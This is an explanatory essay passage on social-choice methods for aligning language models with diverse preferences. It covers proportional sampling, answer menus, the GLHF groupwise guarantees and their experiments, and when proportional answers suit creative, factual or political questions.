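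This limit is loose for a small group, since it would let 20% of people claim 60% of the answers, but the actual gain is often much smaller. If the people in the example who rank C, B, A pretend to rank C, A, B, then B's smallest win rate drops from 50% to 30% and C's probability rises from 16.7% to 20%, which happens to make the result exactly proportional. Standard RLHF and Nash learning fail the third and fourth axioms, since either can produce the same response every time when only 50.1% of people prefer it.

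Many voting theorists think that a response that beats every other by majority vote, called a Condorcet winner, should always win. A method that follows this rule can't also be proportional, because people who prefer other responses never get them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* uses a parameter λ to adjust the balance between the two aims, making each response's probability proportional to bᵢ exp(λbᵢ). When opinion splits 60–40, the model gives the majority's response 60% of the time at λ = 0, about 92% at λ = 10, and almost always when λ is very large.

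The experiments compare the proportional setting, λ = 0, with standard training. The win rate is measured against a random film in the film test and the starting model in the others. The last two columns show the smallest fraction of its fair share that any response, or kind of response, received.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, standard | Worst fraction of fair share, proportional | Worst fraction of fair share, standard |
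|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending 20 films | 59.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 0% |
| Naming a favourite colour | 61.6% | 85.7% | 9% | 0% |
| Pitching answers at a child or a PhD student | 76.1% | 77.0% | 14% | 13% |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 50% | 38% |

The film test used real people's rankings and shows the trade-off clearly. The other three tests used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned on simulated preferences, and the method performed poorly in them. One colour got only 9% of its fair share, and the split between answers at a child's level and at a PhD student's level was almost as lopsided as with standard training. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* attributes part of this to noise from the language model that sorted the answers into types.

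Slips may be a bigger obstacle. The argument for the limits on group sizes assumes that people always vote for their favourite. If there is one good response and nine bad ones, and everybody prefers the good one, it gets all the probability when nobody slips. If people slip on 15% of choices, each bad response wins 15% of its comparisons with the good one. The rule then gives the good response 0.85/(0.85 + 9 × 0.15), or 39%, and the bad ones share the other 61%. A developer who has measured the slip rate with repeated questions could correct the win rates before applying the rule, which looks essential for long lists of responses.

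### A menu with something good for everyone

Varying a model's answer across conversations does little for a person who gets an answer they don't prefer. Offering a menu of several answers lets each person choose the one they like. Ge and colleagues score a menu by how much each person values their favourite item on it, averaged over the population.

Suppose 60% of people value the secular response at 0.9 and the religious one at 0.1, and the other 40% have the opposite values. A menu of both responses scores 0.9, while the secular response alone averages 0.58. If the 60% instead value the secular response at 0.6 and the religious one at 0.5, and the other 40% are unchanged, the menu scores 0.72 and the religious response alone scores 0.66. Adding a second response then raises the score by only 0.06, compared with 0.32 in the first case, which may not be worth the time it takes to read.

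Ge and colleagues prove that a developer who knows enough moments of the population's preferences can find a menu within ε of the best. The developer constructs any population with those moments and chooses the best menu for it. Two populations with the same first r moments differ by at most order D/r, where D is the number of features, so the best menu for one is nearly the best for the other. For embeddings of length at most B, this takes about 2BD/ε moments, up to a constant.

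The number is large because a person's value for a menu has a kink. As someone's tastes shift from secular to religious, the menu's value falls as they like the first item less, then abruptly starts to rise as they like the second more. Moments are averages of polynomials, which are smooth, and only polynomials of very high degree can closely follow a sharp corner. Under Ge and colleagues' bound, with ten features and ε = 0.1, estimating the last of the roughly 200 moments could take at least 10²⁶⁰ people, each answering 200 questions.

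For a menu of two, the first two moments already say a good deal. The value of the better item is

$$\max(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} + \frac{|a-b|}{2},$$

and the average of |a − b| can't exceed the square root of the average of (a − b)², which the second moment supplies. In the lukewarm case this puts the menu's score at no more than 0.79. It can't be below 0.66 either, the average for the religious response alone, and the true score is 0.72. Limits like these won't always pick the best menu, but they can rule out poor ones with two linked answers per person.

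A menu chosen this way needn't be proportional. Suppose three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population and each wants a different response, which the first two groups value at 0.5 and the third at 1. If the menu has room for two responses, the best menu includes the ones wanted by the first and third groups. The second group gets nothing, despite being larger than the third, because the third values its response twice as much. Justified representation, the test for lists of statements, depends only on a group's size, not on how strongly its members feel.

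### Promises to named groups

A developer who knows something about each user does not have to give everyone the same mix of answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, from October 2026, uses groups that the developer names in advance, such as parents or experts. The groups may overlap. The method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), takes one comparison per labeller and trains a policy that depends on which groups the user belongs to.

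The guarantee holds for every group at once. With enough data, each group's average utility is at least about that of the best fixed mix of responses for that group, divided by the distortion factor that Gölz and colleagues found for whole populations. With β = 5, that factor is about 2.5, so each group gets at least 39% of the utility its best mix would give. The guarantee doesn't depend on a group's size, but a smaller group needs a larger total sample before the guarantee is meaningful.

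The guaranteed value is much higher for a group whose members agree. Suppose 80% of a group value the religious response at 0.9 and the secular one at 0.1, and the other 20% feel the opposite. The best fixed response is the religious one, which averages 0.74 across the group. The general guarantee is 0.29, but a second theorem, which accounts for how much members' favourites coincide, raises it to 0.49. If everyone had the same favourite, the guarantee would approach the best possible value.

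Overlapping groups make this difficult. A religious parent belongs to two groups but can receive only one answer, and with 20 groups, a separate policy for each combination could require a million policies. GLHF instead keeps one provisional mix of responses for each group. When a labeller arrives, GLHF blends the mixes of that person's groups, draws one response from the blend and another at random, and has the labeller choose the better one. It then shifts each of those groups' mixes towards the winner and gives groups whose mixes outperform the blend more influence over it. The final policy is the average of the policies from all rounds.

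The guarantee covers one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and it is expensive. For six responses and ten groups, the smallest with 5% of the population, the bound asks for about seven million labellers to ensure with 95% confidence that no fixed mix beats the policy by more than 55 to 45 within any group. (This assumes the same limit on how far the policy can move from the starting mix as in the experiments below.)

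The experiments needed only a few thousand. In one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the policy was trained on votes simulated from their ratings. For the worst-off of six groups, the best fixed mix of coffees was on average 1.08 times as good as what GLHF provided and 1.28 times as good as what Nash learning provided. The ratio for handing out the four coffees at random was 1.12, which is better than Nash learning and close to GLHF. Nash learning had raised the average for the whole population at the expense of several groups.

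GLHF's main requirement is that the developer know which groups labellers belong to during training and which groups users belong to afterwards, perhaps from account settings or stored memories. GLHF gives no separate guarantee to groups that nobody thought to name. If membership in the named groups is unrelated to what people want, GLHF can guarantee no more than Nash learning does. A user who disagrees with most of their group may also get a worse answer than if the model had no information about them.

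### Whether a model should answer in proportion

Suppose the users who ask about grief have the same views as the labellers, 60% secular and 40% religious.

| What the model does | Secular users who get the response they prefer | Religious users who do | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the secular response | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Answers in proportion | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Shows both | 100% | 100% | 100%, with twice as much to read |

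Answering in proportion to the split of opinion is hard to defend when conversations are judged one at a time. It satisfies fewer people than always giving the response the majority prefers, and someone who asks twice may get contradictory advice. A religious user who receives the secular response does not benefit when a stranger receives the religious one.

The case for proportionality depends on what happens across many conversations. If a model always gives the more popular response, a lead of one voter in a thousand decides what everyone reads, and a small shift in opinion reverses it. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling in proportion mainly for creative work and recommendations, where trained models tend to repeat a few high-scoring answers. The objection about strangers is much weaker in these cases, because someone who asks for ten story ideas sees the variety for themselves.

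For advice and policy questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest querying every policy in the ensemble and either presenting the range of answers or combining them into one statement. This seems the better default for the grief question if the model can't ask what the person believes. But it can also distort the split of opinion, because two answers side by side look equally well supported even if 95% of people prefer one. A model could state the proportions, but a grieving person probably doesn't want to hear them.

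People who favour the best average point out that proportions ignore how much is at stake. If 90% slightly prefer a joke that the other 10% find cruel, a proportional model tells it nine times in ten. Average utility can count that harm, provided the data show how strongly people feel. Standard training may also come closer to the best average than its worst cases suggest. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), Oko and colleagues proved that RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards has a distortion of order β, the same order as the best possible. Their result assumes unlimited comparisons in which both responses come from the starting model.

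Proportionality is the wrong aim on questions of fact. If 20% of labellers prefer a confident but false explanation, a proportional model gives it to one user in five. Dropping outlier reward models wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a reward model that is wrong about one subject can match the others on every other subject.

The second GLHF experiment used a factual question, "Why is the sky blue?". Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers, two of them false, while playing people of different ages, education levels and tastes in writing. Choosing among all six at random did much worse than in the coffee study, partly because it gave a false answer a third of the time. The simulated raters rarely liked the false answers best, which limited the damage, but the method's guarantee doesn't exclude a false answer that a group likes. Removing false answers first is safer, with preferences deciding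 only among the rest, where a child and a physicist can reasonably want different explanations.

Someone then has to decide which answers are false. Votes aren't enough for this because they don't show whether people disagree about the truth or about the style. Written reasons like those in Community Alignment would help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement.

Political controversies are harder, because accurate answers can still favour one side. Halpern and colleagues don't think a model should mirror the population on these questions, and they consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, often safer. They add that a neutral answer can hide a slanted framing and that frequent refusals make a model less useful. Many such questions mix facts with values. Someone who asks whether their town should accept a nuclear power station needs the same accident figures whatever the local majority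 thinks of them. People differ on how to weigh those figures against jobs or the view from the hills, and a model can set out several positions on that without giving any of them a quota.
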